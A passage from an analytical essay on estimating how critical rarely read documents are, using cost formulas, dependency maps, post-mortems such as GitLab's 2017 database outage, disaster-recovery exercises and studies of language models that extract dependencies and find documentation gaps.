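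NNSA also denied that it had forgotten the recipe for FOGBANK. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of building a complex production line from scratch. NNSA conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder, but it didn't directly address GAO's statement that few records existed. In a separate post, the Center argued that poor planning had contributed at least as much as the shortage of trained people and modern facilities.

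Better records might not have solved the hardest technical problem. Engineers spent months trying to understand why the new Fogbank underperformed, according to an editorial by Microsoft (2016) on software documentation. Modern cleaning methods removed more of an impurity that the original material had depended on. The people who first made Fogbank had never documented the impurity's role, apparently because they hadn't noticed it.

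Suppose good records would have prevented only a tenth of the cost, or about $7 million, and that they are needed once in 20 years. They would still have been worth about $345,000 a year, far more than the cost of storing them. This calculation relies on hindsight, since Fogbank is famous because NNSA needed it again. A fair estimate of how often such records are needed would have to include all the discontinued processes that nobody restarted.

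Some organisations keep everything. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of most American warheads. Keeping everything avoids the risk of throwing away the wrong record, but someone who needs one welding procedure still has to find the right box.

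Norbury's design record is a much smaller case of the same kind. If staff need it once in ten years, and without it two engineers would spend three weeks working out why the billing system rounds invoices up, the loss might be £12,000 each time, or £1,200 a year. The calendar is worth more, at £1 for each of its 9,000 views. So the formula doesn't always give a higher value to the rarely read document. The estimate for the design record would rise if the engineers might unknowingly remove a rule that a customer's contract requires, since that mistake could cost far more than their time.

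These cases show the losses that missing knowledge can cause, but none shows that usage-based ranking caused a loss. Google compares having a playbook with not having one, the GDPR deadline applies whatever search engine a company uses, and NNSA never had adequate Fogbank records for a search engine to rank low.

### An obsolete runbook that is dangerous to follow

High criticality justifies keeping a document and ranking it near the top only if the document is correct. Suppose the company with the $60,000 runbook has changed its backup system since anyone last edited the runbook, and the old steps would now overwrite the only good backup. Following them would cost $3 million, while having no runbook would cost $600,000.

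Let q be the probability that the runbook is wrong in this way. If the company keeps it and the engineer follows it without noticing the error, the expected loss at the next failure is q × $3 million. Removing it leads to a loss of $600,000. Keeping it is better only if

q < 600,000 / 3,000,000 = 20%

If the chance of a dangerous error in the runbook is above 20%, the company would be better off without it, and moving it up the search results would do harm. Keeping the runbook would be safer if an engineer noticed the error in time, but people are probably less likely to notice errors at three in the morning.

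A runbook may also be more likely to be wrong during an outage than on an ordinary day. Google reports, again without data, that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. The change that breaks a database may also make its runbook out of date.

Besides keeping or deleting the runbook, the company can test and correct it. When q is 20%, the danger costs an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $60,000 a year. If two engineers can test the runbook on a spare machine for $2,000 and correct it, the test pays for itself in about 12 days on average. High criticality is therefore a good reason to check a document before deciding how prominently to show it.

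The same GAO report contains a real example, although it concerns a requirement rather than a runbook. NNSA followed requirements written in the 1960s when it refurbished the B61 bomb, so it tested the bomb under conditions that the military no longer used. According to GAO, the military command responsible for the requirement should have reviewed it in 2001 and 2002. The command told NNSA two years later that the requirement was unnecessary, and took until March 2006 to change it. Meanwhile, NNSA had tried to develop an alternative material, with an $11 million cost overrun. A timely review might have avoided that work. The requirement was official and NNSA followed it, so neither its status nor its use showed that it was obsolete.

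### Business impact analysis

Organisations already have a method for judging consequences separately from use. A business impact analysis works out what would happen to an organisation if it lost something it relies on, such as a computer system. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* makes it the second of seven steps in planning for a system failure, after writing a policy and before choosing protective measures. Its purpose is to connect a system with the work that depends on it, and then describe the consequences of a disruption. The planner does this in three stages:

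1. List the business processes that the system supports, and estimate how long each can be down before the harm becomes intolerable.
2. Identify what staff need in order to restart those processes, such as equipment, software, data and people.
3. Decide the order in which to restore things.

At Norbury, dispatch depends on the orders database. Suppose dispatch can manage with paper lists for four hours before lorries start leaving half empty. Restoring the database takes three hours with the runbook and nine without it, so Norbury can stay within the four-hour limit only if the engineer has the runbook. The second stage would therefore list the runbook as something staff need to keep dispatch running. Its four views last year would not affect the analysis.

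Quinn and colleagues extend the method beyond outages to cases where information leaks or becomes unreliable. They look at harm to an organisation's mission, finances and reputation, and warn that an asset's value may be much greater than the cost of replacing it. Somebody at Norbury could retype the breach procedure in an afternoon, but the wages for that afternoon don't reflect the procedure's value during a breach. They also recommend considering partial losses, in which something still works but less well. A runbook with nine correct steps and one wrong one is an example.

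They deliberately leave probability out of the impact analysis and assess it later, in the risk analysis. In the formula's terms, their criticality corresponds roughly to L, whereas criticality as defined above also includes the need rate. Separating impact from probability is useful because a manager may have a good idea of what an hour without the orders database costs but no idea how often the database will fail. If she has to give a single combined answer, nobody can tell which part was a guess.

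The method has limits when applied to documents. Planners usually analyse whole systems, but an important system may have hundreds of pages about it, most of them old meeting notes. Norbury would need another step to work out which pages the restart requires. The results also depend on the participants' judgment and go out of date. According to NIST's guide, planners may have to repeat the analysis as a system's design changes.

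### How hospitals sort drugs by spending and by need

Hospital pharmacies face a similar problem. They stock thousands of items and can't watch them all equally closely, so many pharmacies sort their stock in two ways.

ABC analysis sorts items by yearly spending, which is unit price times the number of units used. Class A contains the few items that typically account for around 70% of the money. Class B accounts for roughly the next 20%, and class C contains the many items that make up the rest. VED analysis sorts the same items by clinical need. Vital drugs are those whose absence could quickly cause deaths. A hospital can manage without essential drugs only for a short time, and a shortage of desirable drugs does little immediate harm.

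The ABC calculation uses both price and quantity used, so it partly resembles a usage signal. A cheap antidote that doctors give twice a year will be in class C however many lives it saves. VED analysis ignores how often doctors use a drug.

In 2010, Devnani, Gupta and Nigah published both analyses for the pharmacy store of a large teaching hospital in India, which stocked 421 items.

| Class | Items | Share of yearly spending |
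| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 58 | 70% |
| B | 92 | 20% |
| C | 271 | 10% |
| Vital | 51 | 17% |
| Essential | 250 | 72% |
| Desirable | 120 | 10% |

They then put the 93 items that were in class A or vital into a top group for the closest control. Class A had 58 items and 51 items were vital, which adds up to 109, so 16 items must have been both. The other 35 vital items, more than two thirds of the 51, were outside class A. A pharmacist who watched only the expensive items would have given those 35 less attention.

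The comparison with documents is imperfect, because spending isn't the same as popularity, and a pharmacy can reorder a drug while a company may be unable to recreate a record. Staff could also judge all 421 items by hand, which would be much harder with Norbury's 40,000 documents. VED classes depend on opinion, and two groups of doctors might classify the same drugs differently. The counts show how far the two orderings can differ in a real store, but not whether closer control prevented any shortages.

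### Anyone can imagine a catastrophe

One obvious objection is that people can easily invent a disaster for any document. An employee who wants to keep the 2015 office floor plan could argue that firefighters might need it to rescue people from a burning building. If every owner argues like this, every document will be labeled critical and the label will be useless.

The formula gives a sceptic several things to check. Suppose a fire could cause $5 million of harm that a floor plan would prevent, and such fires happen once in 200 years. That comes to $25,000 a year. But there is a current plan on the wall by the entrance, and it would do the job in 99% of cases. The old plan's criticality is then

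(1/200) × $5,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = $250 a year

The employee might reply that such fires happen every 20 years and that the plan on the wall is missing half the time, which would raise the figure to $125,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, but the disagreement is now about specific facts. The company can look up how often offices like its own burn and check whether the plan is on the wall. An imagined disaster usually looks much smaller once the person imagining it has to estimate how often it happens and how much difference the document would make.

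The objection is harder to dismiss because official guidance from Quinn and colleagues advises people to consider the worst case when they judge impact, such as an online shop going down on its busiest day of the year. This shows how bad things could get, but multiplying the worst loss by the frequency of ordinary failures can mislead. Suppose an outage costs $100,000 an hour on most days and $500,000 an hour on the ten busiest. If failures are equally likely on any day, the restore runbook is worth about $67,000 a year. Using the busiest-day cost for every failure gives $300,000, which is four and a half times too high. If heavy traffic makes the database more likely to fail, the true figure would be in between.

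If everyone applies the same worst-case rule, some of the exaggeration cancels out when the company compares documents, but not all of it, because the worst case is much worse for some documents than for others. Quinn and colleagues recommend that senior managers set common criteria, which at least prevents each department from choosing its own definition of a disaster.

A company can also limit how many documents go into the high band. If Norbury allowed 2,000 of its 40,000, an owner adding one to a full list would have to argue that it mattered more than a document already there. The hospital's vital class, which held 51 of 421 items, suggests that people can keep such a category fairly small. But the right limit is hard to know, and a strict one could exclude a document that deserves protection.

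Dependencies, past incidents and the knowledge of the people responsible can all improve an estimate of how much the document would help in an event that has never happened at the company. The need rate for such an event is harder to estimate, and two honest people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

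## Estimating criticality from dependencies

A company usually has a rough idea of what it would lose if an important service stopped, but rarely of what it would lose without a particular document. It can use a dependency map, a graph linking documents to the services, duties and other documents that rely on them, to infer a document's importance from what depends on it. If Norbury knows that a failure of the orders database is very expensive, and that engineers need the restore runbook to recover from one, it can infer that the runbook is critical without looking at how often it is viewed.

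The map's nodes are services, legal duties, alerts (automatic warnings that something has failed) and documents. Each arrow runs from one node to another that it needs, for example from an alert to the runbook for dealing with it.

### Where the arrows come from

Most companies already record some of these dependencies, though rarely in one place. A service catalogue lists a company's software and what each piece relies on. In Backstage, one such catalogue, "dependsOn" means that one item needs another to function, as when a service needs a storage system (*Well-known Relations between Catalog Entities*). Backstage usually creates this relation from a field in the item's description. Many IT departments also keep a configuration management database, which *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes as a repository of servers, applications and other assets, with the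 dependencies between them.

These records mostly cover technology, so they might show Norbury that dispatch relies on the orders database but not that the database needs a runbook. Alert definitions can record the missing link to a runbook. Operate First's *Prometheus Alerting Consistency*, a standard for alerts in the monitoring software Prometheus, requires every alert to link to the runbook for fixing the problem. Nais, a platform for running applications, has optional fields for this link and for the consequence of the failure, so an alert with both filled in connects the runbook to the loss at stake. GitLab's *Alert Playbook Management* also tells authors to link from the playbook back to the alert's definition and to list the dependencies that could cause the alert.

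To find the documents that its legal duties depend on, a company can use the list of controls it shows its auditors. One control might state that Norbury reports data breaches within 72 hours, and cite the breach procedure. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proposes a scheme for managing the configuration of AI agents. The scheme has a separate category for such links, which connect an item to policies, evidence, compliance requirements and owners.

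Links between documents are the easiest to collect, but many of them are only mentions. The map should therefore label each arrow "needs" or "mentions", and only the "needs" arrows should count when tracing the effects of losing a document.

### Passing loss bands along the arrows

The calculation has five steps:

1. Put each service and duty in a low, moderate or high loss band, according to what one failure would cost. A business impact analysis can supply these bands.
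2. Pass each node's band along its "needs" arrows.
3. Lower the band by one level on any arrow where another document would serve almost as well.
4. If a node receives several bands, keep the highest.
5. Repeat until no band changes.

With the bands numbered 1 to 3, and 0 for no band, this is

b(v) = max( a(v), max<sub>u</sub> [b(u) − s(u, v)] )

Here a(v) is the band staff gave node v directly, which is 0 for most documents. The inner maximum is taken over every node u that needs v, and s(u, v) is 1 if there is a good substitute for v and 0 otherwise. If every node starts at a(v), bands can only rise, and none can rise more than three times. The calculation therefore always ends, even if two documents need each other.

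A small map of Norbury might have seven nodes, with bands divided at £1,000 and £50,000. The runbook and the breach procedure both mention the calendar because it lists who covers for each team.

| Node | Kind | Band from staff | Nodes that need it | Nodes that mention it | Final band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders database | Service | High | None | None | High |
| Database alert | Alert | None | Orders database | None | High |
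| Restore runbook | Document | None | Database alert | None | High |
| Breach notification | Legal duty | High | None | None | High |
| Breach procedure | Document | None | Breach notification | None | High |
| Leave booking | Service | Low | None | None | Low |
| Holiday calendar | Document | None | Leave booking | Restore runbook, breach procedure | Low |

The restore runbook has only one incoming link, but it inherits the highest band.

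An inherited band is an upper limit, because a document usually prevents only part of the loss. Missing the breach deadline would cost Norbury about £100,000, which puts the duty in the high band. But the procedure saves only about £25,000 per breach, a moderate amount, mostly because Norbury would usually meet the deadline without it. Norbury should therefore treat the high band as a list of documents to examine more closely.

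Estimates of criticality must also account for substitutes. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) describes Dependency Modelling, a method that The Open Group, a standards body, published in 2016. It distinguishes AND relationships, where a goal needs all of its dependencies to work, from OR relationships, where it needs only one. If the database supplier's manual contains the same steps as Norbury's runbook, the two form an OR, and both drop to the moderate band. A clean-up tool might then delete the manual because it is only moderate, and later delete the runbook for the same reason. To prevent this, Norbury has to recalculate after every removal, so that the runbook returns to the high band once the manual is gone.

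Lowering a document by a whole band is also a large discount. If not having the runbook would cost £600,000, a substitute would have to prevent about 92% of that loss to bring it below £50,000. A manual that covers half the steps shouldn't change the band.

### Counting links or finding single points of failure

A simpler method is to count how many links point to each document. On Norbury's small map, the calendar has three such links and the runbook has one. On the real wiki, every team's page might link to the calendar.

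PageRank gives a similar result. It models a reader who usually follows a random link (85% of the time in the standard version) and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it. If both kinds of arrow count as links, the calendar scores 0.38, the runbook 0.17 and the breach procedure 0.12.

PageRank adds up the contributions from incoming links, so a page can get a high score from many unimportant references. The loss-band method keeps only the highest band, so a hundred low-band services can't put the calendar in the high band.

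PageRank also divides a page's score among its outgoing links. If restoring the database requires five documents, each would get only a fifth of what the database passes on. But each document is a single point of failure, meaning that losing it alone would make the restore fail, so each should inherit the full band.

Link counts can also favor pages that are already popular, because authors tend to link to pages they know. In Cho and Roy's web data, the pages that started with the most links gained most of the new ones. A runbook that few people know about will probably have few links.

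Counting links makes more sense for services. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (Trivedi and Pranava, 2026) plans how to move 20 small services between machines, and uses the number of services that call each one to estimate how far a disruption would spread. This is reasonable because all the callers might fail at once, but it measures only how many services would be affected, not how serious each failure would be.

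ClickDistance, an early structural signal that Microsoft built into SharePoint, boosts documents that are close to an authoritative page, regardless of how many links point to them. Its usefulness here depends on which page is treated as authoritative. The calendar is probably one link from Norbury's home page, and the runbook might be five links away. If the authoritative page were a list of emergency procedures, the runbook would be one link away and would get the larger boost.

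### Finding dependencies automatically

Norbury can't draw every arrow by hand for 40,000 documents. Software can find links between services by watching network traffic. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that adds an identifier to one packet of each connection so that software on the receiving machine can tell which service sent it. The tests covered three applications, with 16 to 34 dependencies each, under three network set-ups. In most of the nine combinations, the program found every dependency and reported no false ones.

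The time needed to complete the map depended more on how often the services communicated than on how many there were. If the orders database contacts a spare server only during a restore, months of ordinary traffic won't show that it needs the server. Trivedi and Pranava found 32 dependencies in three minutes of traffic, but they had built the test system themselves and kept it busy. They acknowledge that they have no evidence about rarely used connections. Mapping dependencies from traffic can therefore miss what is needed in a rare emergency, just as counting views can.

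Traffic can't show which documents a service needs, but a language model can look for these dependencies in the documents themselves. Models do well when the text names each dependency, as program code does. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that a model correctly identified all the dependencies of 93.22% of the functions the researchers checked.

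Dependencies are harder to identify from ordinary prose. Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, gave OpenAI's o3 model written requirements for a bookstore and a pet clinic and asked it to design the services and the links between them. They compared the model's links with those in real versions of the two systems, using the F1 score, which is 1 only if a model finds every link and adds no false ones. The model scored about 0.61 without examples, mainly because it added too many links, and about 0.82 with examples. These results come from two small systems and a single run for each condition.

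The results were much worse on technical documents about gas, water and electricity systems. Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling*, combined the output of three small open models and compared it with a handmade list of components and dependencies from nine documents. The models found 197 of the 284 components on the list, but got the components and direction right for only 4 of the 102 dependencies. They also proposed 2,495 components that were not on the list.

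Strict matching explains a little of this, since "waste water treatment plant" did not count as "wastewater treatment plant", but only 91 unmatched components differed from the list in such small ways. The list was also conservative, so some unmatched proposals may have been correct. Larger models would probably do better, but the study didn't test any. Nurjahan and colleagues treat the output as a draft for people to review.

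Matching a problem to an existing runbook is closer to what Norbury needs, and here the results are more encouraging. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, tested five search methods on 314 real incidents and 112 troubleshooting guides at Microsoft. One difficulty is that an incident report describes symptoms, such as slow sign-ins, while a guide describes the solution. In their best method, a language model writes a description of the problem that each section of a guide solves. It also lists details such as service names and error codes. The score for incident I and guide T is

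score(I, T) = α × (best match between I and any section of T) + (1 − α) × (overlap in names and codes)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. Using the best section prevents a long guide from ranking lower just because most of it covers other problems.

This method put the right guide first for 54.78% of incidents and in the top five for 82.48%. An ordinary text search did so for 46.20% and 81.20%, so the method mainly improved the first suggestion. The "right" guide was the one recorded by the engineer who resolved the incident. The test therefore covers guides that people had already found, and doesn't measure how well the method finds one that nobody has used. The test also used 112 guides, far fewer than the documents in Norbury's repository.

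A list of five suggestions is useful for building a map because an engineer can check it on a quiet day. Suppose Norbury has 300 alerts with no links, each has a suitable runbook, and the method works as well as it did at Microsoft. The right runbook would be among the five suggestions for about 247 alerts. Checking all 300 alerts would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

Software may be able to carry out a guide once someone has chosen it. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of about 94% for this task, but that figure doesn't measure how reliably software finds the right guide.

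### Missing arrows and missing nodes

A runbook with no incoming dependency link gets no criticality band, however critical it is. This can happen when an alert rule doesn't link to its runbook. The Tor Project's *add runbooks for every alert in Prometheus* notes that some alert rules have only "TODO" where the link should be, and describes a plan to check automatically for a valid web address. GitLab's placeholder page, *Alerts Should Have Runbook Annotations*, asks engineers to report the missing link.

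Writing the missing runbooks takes much more work than running the check. If 100 of Norbury's alerts had no runbook and each runbook took two hours to write, one person would need five weeks to write them all. A team in a hurry could also pass the check by linking to an empty page.

Dependency maps sometimes omit whole nodes. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) builds a map from records of calls between services and leaves out databases, because their failure shows up in the services that rely on them. That may be adequate for simulating outages, but Norbury's restore runbook would have no database node to inherit criticality from.

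The design record has a similar problem, since the billing system runs without it. Norbury could add "changing the billing system" to the map as a task with its own loss band, and draw an arrow from it to the record. But staff would have to think of tasks that nobody is currently doing, and they will miss some.

### Outdated catalogues

Suppose Norbury replaced its orders database last year but never updated the catalogue. The old runbook would keep its high band, and the new one would inherit no criticality. Norbury could ask the people responsible for the entries to check them, but the catalogue may list the wrong people.

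*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to work out who was responsible for 100 cloud resources from tickets, code history and audit logs. The system weighted people and teams by how closely they were connected to each resource. It found 92.1% of the owners, and 86.6% of its suggestions were right, compared with 54.8% and 77.4% for a general-purpose agent. The researchers work for a security company and tested their own system in one organisation. They counted only owners that at least one of the two systems had found, so the true share of owners found is probably lower.

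Norbury could also compare the catalogue with network traffic, but monitoring can slow a busy system. Trivedi and Pranava measured a rise in median response time from 112 to 542 milliseconds on a heavily loaded server, and they recommend monitoring at quiet times. Norbury should use traffic to add arrows, not delete them, because a dependency that matters only in an emergency may produce no traffic for years.

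### Knowledge that only one person has

If only one engineer knows the restart sequence for the orders system, the map has no document for an arrow to point to, and the system looks the same as one that needs no instructions. Norbury can add the engineer as a node to show that she is a single point of failure, and then ask her to write down the steps.

Such people are hard to find when they have no official role. Much of the advantage of Gilat and colleagues' system came from identifying people who build and change resources without being listed as owners. Teams can then add what these people know to the map by hand. Datadog's *Manage and Map Dependencies* describes how teams can do this in Datadog's software catalogue, adding dependencies that automatic detection doesn't provide.

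Making the map mainly takes up the time of experienced staff. If Norbury had 20 such people and each spent two days explaining and checking the instructions, that would take 40 working days. Somebody also has to update the map when one of them leaves.

### When everything becomes critical

On a densely linked map, the high band can spread to almost every document. Suppose each document has "needs" arrows to five others, with no overlap. The sixth step from the restore runbook would add 15,625 documents to the band, and the seventh would cover the rest of the repository. Models that add too many links, as o3 did without examples, would make this worse.

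Lowering the band at every step would stop the spread, but it would also underrate the documents the map is supposed to protect. The restore runbook is two steps from the orders database, so its band would fall from high to low. Norbury could instead lower the band only on arrows between documents, but then a page of emergency passwords, which the engineer can reach only through the runbook, would get a moderate band even though the restore can't proceed without it.

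Another remedy is to pass the high band only along arrows that a person has confirmed. Confirming 2,000 arrows at one minute each would take about 33 hours, and Norbury would have to repeat some of the work as its systems changed. It could reduce the work by starting with the high-band services and duties and following only the arrows that lead out from them.

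## Estimating criticality from incident reports and exercises

A dependency map contains only the dependencies that somebody thought to record. After a serious failure, many organisations write a post-mortem, a review of what happened, why, and what to change. It can show which documents people consulted during the failure, which they couldn't find, which were wrong, and how much time they lost as a result. Norbury can use this evidence to correct its map and replace some of the guesses in the criticality formula.

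### Scoring documents from post-mortems

Someone who reads a post-mortem can give each document one or more of four codes.

| Code | What happened | Hours to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used | Staff followed the document and it helped | Hours it saved |
| Not found | The document existed, but staff couldn't find it in time | Hours spent searching or improvising |
| Wrong | The document had an error or lacked a necessary step | Hours lost as a result |
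| Unwritten | Nobody had written down what staff needed | Hours spent working it out |

The codes and hours then give a yearly score for each document:

score = (k / T) × Σ (c × h)

Here k is the cost of an hour of outage, T is the number of years the post-mortems cover, and h is the number of hours for each code. The factor c is 1 if the post-mortem gives the hours and 0.5 if the reader had to infer them.

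Suppose Norbury has 20 years of post-mortems, the orders database failed twice in that time, and an hour of outage costs £100,000. The restore runbook gets these codes:

| Failure | What happened | Code | Hours | Source of the hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | An engineer searched for the runbook | Not found | 2 | Stated |
| First | She then followed it | Used | 4 | Inferred |
| Second | The runbook named the wrong backup server | Wrong | 1 | Stated |
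| Second | The other steps worked | Used | 5 | Inferred |

The score is £37,500 a year. Halving the inferred hours is arbitrary, so Norbury should also try leaving them out, which gives £15,000, and counting them in full, which gives £60,000. The whole range comes from the hours saved, which are hard to estimate because nobody can see how the same failure would have gone without the runbook.

Microsoft has more data on this because its engineers open troubleshooting guides, which are similar to runbooks, through tracked links. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used clicks on these links to match about 4,800 guides to incidents over four months. Incidents serious enough to alert an engineer at once took about 13 hours on average to bring under control when they had a guide, and about 19 when they didn't. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft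 incidents with a guide ended about 2.3 times faster.

Neither comparison proves that the guides saved the time. Engineers tend to write guides for familiar problems, which may be quicker to fix anyway. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found the same pattern, but also that incidents ended sooner when an automatic monitor detected them. Monitors often link to a guide, so some of the apparent benefit of guides may come from the monitors.

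Engineers' comments on a guide can also reveal errors without a post-mortem. Shetty and colleagues classified 428 comments on Microsoft's guides. About 32% concerned missing information, 13% broken links, 11% incorrect information and 7% empty guides.

### GitLab's database outage

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost part of its main database in January 2017. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives this timeline:

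| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January, 17:20 | An engineer takes a copy of the live database for a test |
| 19:00 | The load on the database rises, and many users can't post comments |
| 23:00 | The standby database falls behind and stops receiving updates |
| 23:30 | An engineer deletes the main database's files by mistake |
| 1 February, 17:00 | The database is back, apart from some settings for notifying other systems |
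| 18:00 | Engineers finish the restoration |

The extra load came partly from spam and partly from a program that was deleting a GitLab employee's account after a false abuse report. To get the standby working again, engineers had to empty its data directory and run a copying program called pg_basebackup. The program seemed to hang, and trying again with different settings didn't help. One engineer suspected that leftover files were the problem and meant to empty the standby's directory again, but emptied the one on the main server instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

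The program had not hung. It waits silently until the main server starts sending data. Another engineer knew this but wasn't there that night.

GitLab then looked for a copy to restore from.

| Recovery method | Its state that night |
| --- | --- |
| Daily backups | The storage was empty, because the backup program was the wrong version and failed every time |
| Azure disk snapshots | GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers |
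| Standby database | Engineers had already emptied it |
| Snapshots for the test environment | One was almost 24 hours old and another six hours old |

The failed backups had triggered warning emails, but the mail server rejected them. GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test. Copying it from slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab lost the database changes made after 17:20, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' stored code survived.

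GitLab states that neither its runbooks nor the official pg_basebackup documentation clearly explained the silent wait. The runbook for rebuilding the standby is therefore coded as "wrong". GitLab doesn't say whether anyone opened the runbook that night, how often staff had read it before, or whether a clear explanation would have prevented the deletion.

The number of hours to count depends on whether one extra sentence would have stopped the engineer from deleting anything. About half an hour passed between the standby's failure and the deletion, and engineers spent some of it on unrelated settings, so a strict count is half an hour at most. A reader who thinks the sentence would have prevented the deletion would add the 18-hour outage, which makes the total 37 times as high.

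The higher figure is plausible, since the engineer was trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. But other changes might also have prevented the deletion, such as a command prompt that showed more clearly which server the engineer was using. Crediting each change with the full 18 hours would give a total longer than the outage, so it would be safer to treat 18 hours as an upper limit for the runbook.

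GitLab doesn't mention whether it had instructions for restoring the daily backup, but they would have saved almost nothing because the backup didn't exist. They also couldn't have made the slow disks faster. A document can therefore look critical on a dependency map and still be useless in a real failure because something else it relies on is broken.

GitLab planned more than a dozen improvements, including better runbooks for the standby database, hourly snapshots and automatic tests of restoring from backups. It also planned to appoint an owner for data durability. GitLab concluded that nobody had regularly tested the backup procedure because the procedure had no owner.

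### Disaster-recovery exercises

Disaster-recovery exercises have people use documents before a real emergency requires them. This provides evidence of a document's criticality that ordinary traffic doesn't, and can also expose errors in the document. Similarly, if GitLab had tried to restore a daily backup on an ordinary day, it would have found the storage empty before it needed the backup.

Google started its programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google, describes it as an annual exercise lasting several days. Staff deliberately cause failures in live systems and business processes. They also keep experts and leaders from taking part, so everyone else has to rely on what is written down. In terms of the criticality formula, the absence of these experts and leaders removes a substitute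 for the documents.

One exercise simulated an earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters. Google had a written plan for staff to communicate by conference call in an emergency, but only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. The account doesn't describe what Google changed between the exercises, and some people may have remembered the plan from the first one.

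Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre. The staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without their usual approvers. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where it was. They found an employee willing to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

Both documents would get the code "not found", and Google learned this without a real disaster. Norbury could run a much smaller exercise by asking ten engineers to find out how to restore the orders database. Suppose only two find the runbook within five minutes. With a criticality of £60,000 a year, a 20% chance of finding the runbook means an expected loss of £48,000 a year from failed searches. Because the sample is so small, the true chance could easily be anywhere from 6% to 51%. But even at 51% the expected loss would be about £29,000 a year, enough to justify making the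 runbook easier to find. Norbury could also reuse the engineers' queries to test its ranker.

If some of the engineers then restored a spare copy of the database with the runbook and others without it, Norbury could measure how many hours the runbook saves. The engineers would probably also find any wrong steps in it. But an exercise doesn't show how often the database will fail, so Norbury still has to estimate the need rate some other way.

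An exercise also adds views to the runbook. If a clean-up tool lists documents that haven't been viewed for 180 days, an exercise every five months would keep the runbook off the list. Norbury shouldn't treat those views as evidence of need, though, because an exercise could add just as many to an unimportant document.

DiRT, a large exercise, takes up the time of hundreds of people over several days and has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. *Weathering the Unexpected* recommends starting small, with willing teams. Norbury could begin with the documents that its dependency map puts in the high band.

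### Finding gaps from support tickets

Most organisations have far more support tickets than disasters. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a system at Amazon that uses tickets to find gaps in the documentation of a service for A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product). It works like this:

1. An AI agent reads a ticket and drafts an answer using only the documentation.
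2. Another agent compares the draft with the answer from the engineer who resolved the ticket.
3. If the engineer supplied something that the documentation lacks, the system records a gap.
4. A further agent drafts a correction, and a person reviews it before it goes into the documentation.

The system can do the same with tickets that engineers resolved long ago. In a 43-day trial, it processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. 34 gaps came from past tickets and 28 from new ones, while 21 had no recorded source. Over 90% of the gaps were topics with no documentation.

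An agent called the Student looks for gaps in the documentation that no ticket has revealed. It writes questions on topics users haven't asked about, and the system checks whether the documentation contains the answers. At Norbury, such an agent might ask how to restore the orders database if the usual backup server has also failed. If the runbook didn't cover this, Norbury would learn of the gap without having an outage first.

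The Student found only six of the 92 gaps. Masoero doesn't report how many questions the Student asked, so its success rate is unknown. The Student's method suits rarely needed documents better than tickets do, because it doesn't depend on anyone having had the problem. However, an unanswered question doesn't show how much harm the gap would cause. Norbury would still need its dependency map to tell that a gap in the restore runbook matters more than one in the lunch menu.

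To test whether the corrections helped, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the original tickets again. Three language models compared the old and new answers without being told which was which, and a majority chose the new one for 25 tickets (71%). In one check on this result, a person reviewed the answers blind and preferred the new one in 74% of cases. This is reasonable evidence that the corrections improved answers to those tickets, but Masoero didn't test related questions.

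The agent's drafts were less reliable than one would want for an emergency. The engineers' answers confirmed 245 of the drafts' 1,121 factual claims and contradicted 57. Nearly all the others concerned points the answers didn't address. Of the claims the engineers did address, 81% were correct.

The trial covered one service, and Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing corrections. The system marked all 92 gaps as fixed, mostly in one batch at the end, but the documentation's history contains changes labelled with only seven of them.

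The system also gives higher priority to gaps that appear in more tickets or that caused a wrong answer. Masoero notes that recurring gaps were more often high priority and takes this to confirm that recurrence is a useful signal. The argument is circular, because recurrence helps determine priority. For Norbury, prioritizing gaps by recurrence would bring back the problem with counting views, because a gap in the restore runbook might produce only one ticket in ten years.

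### Language models as readers of incident reports

Coding old post-mortems by hand takes time, and a language model could do some of the work. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 460 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The models extracted facts such as the affected service and the start and end times, with an accuracy of about 75% to 95%, depending on the company.

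Times matter most for the score. With examples in the prompt, some models got every start time right in Microsoft's reports, but in Google's reports the six models got only about 26% to 65% right. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. But the test didn't measure whether the models could identify which documents people had used or failed to find.

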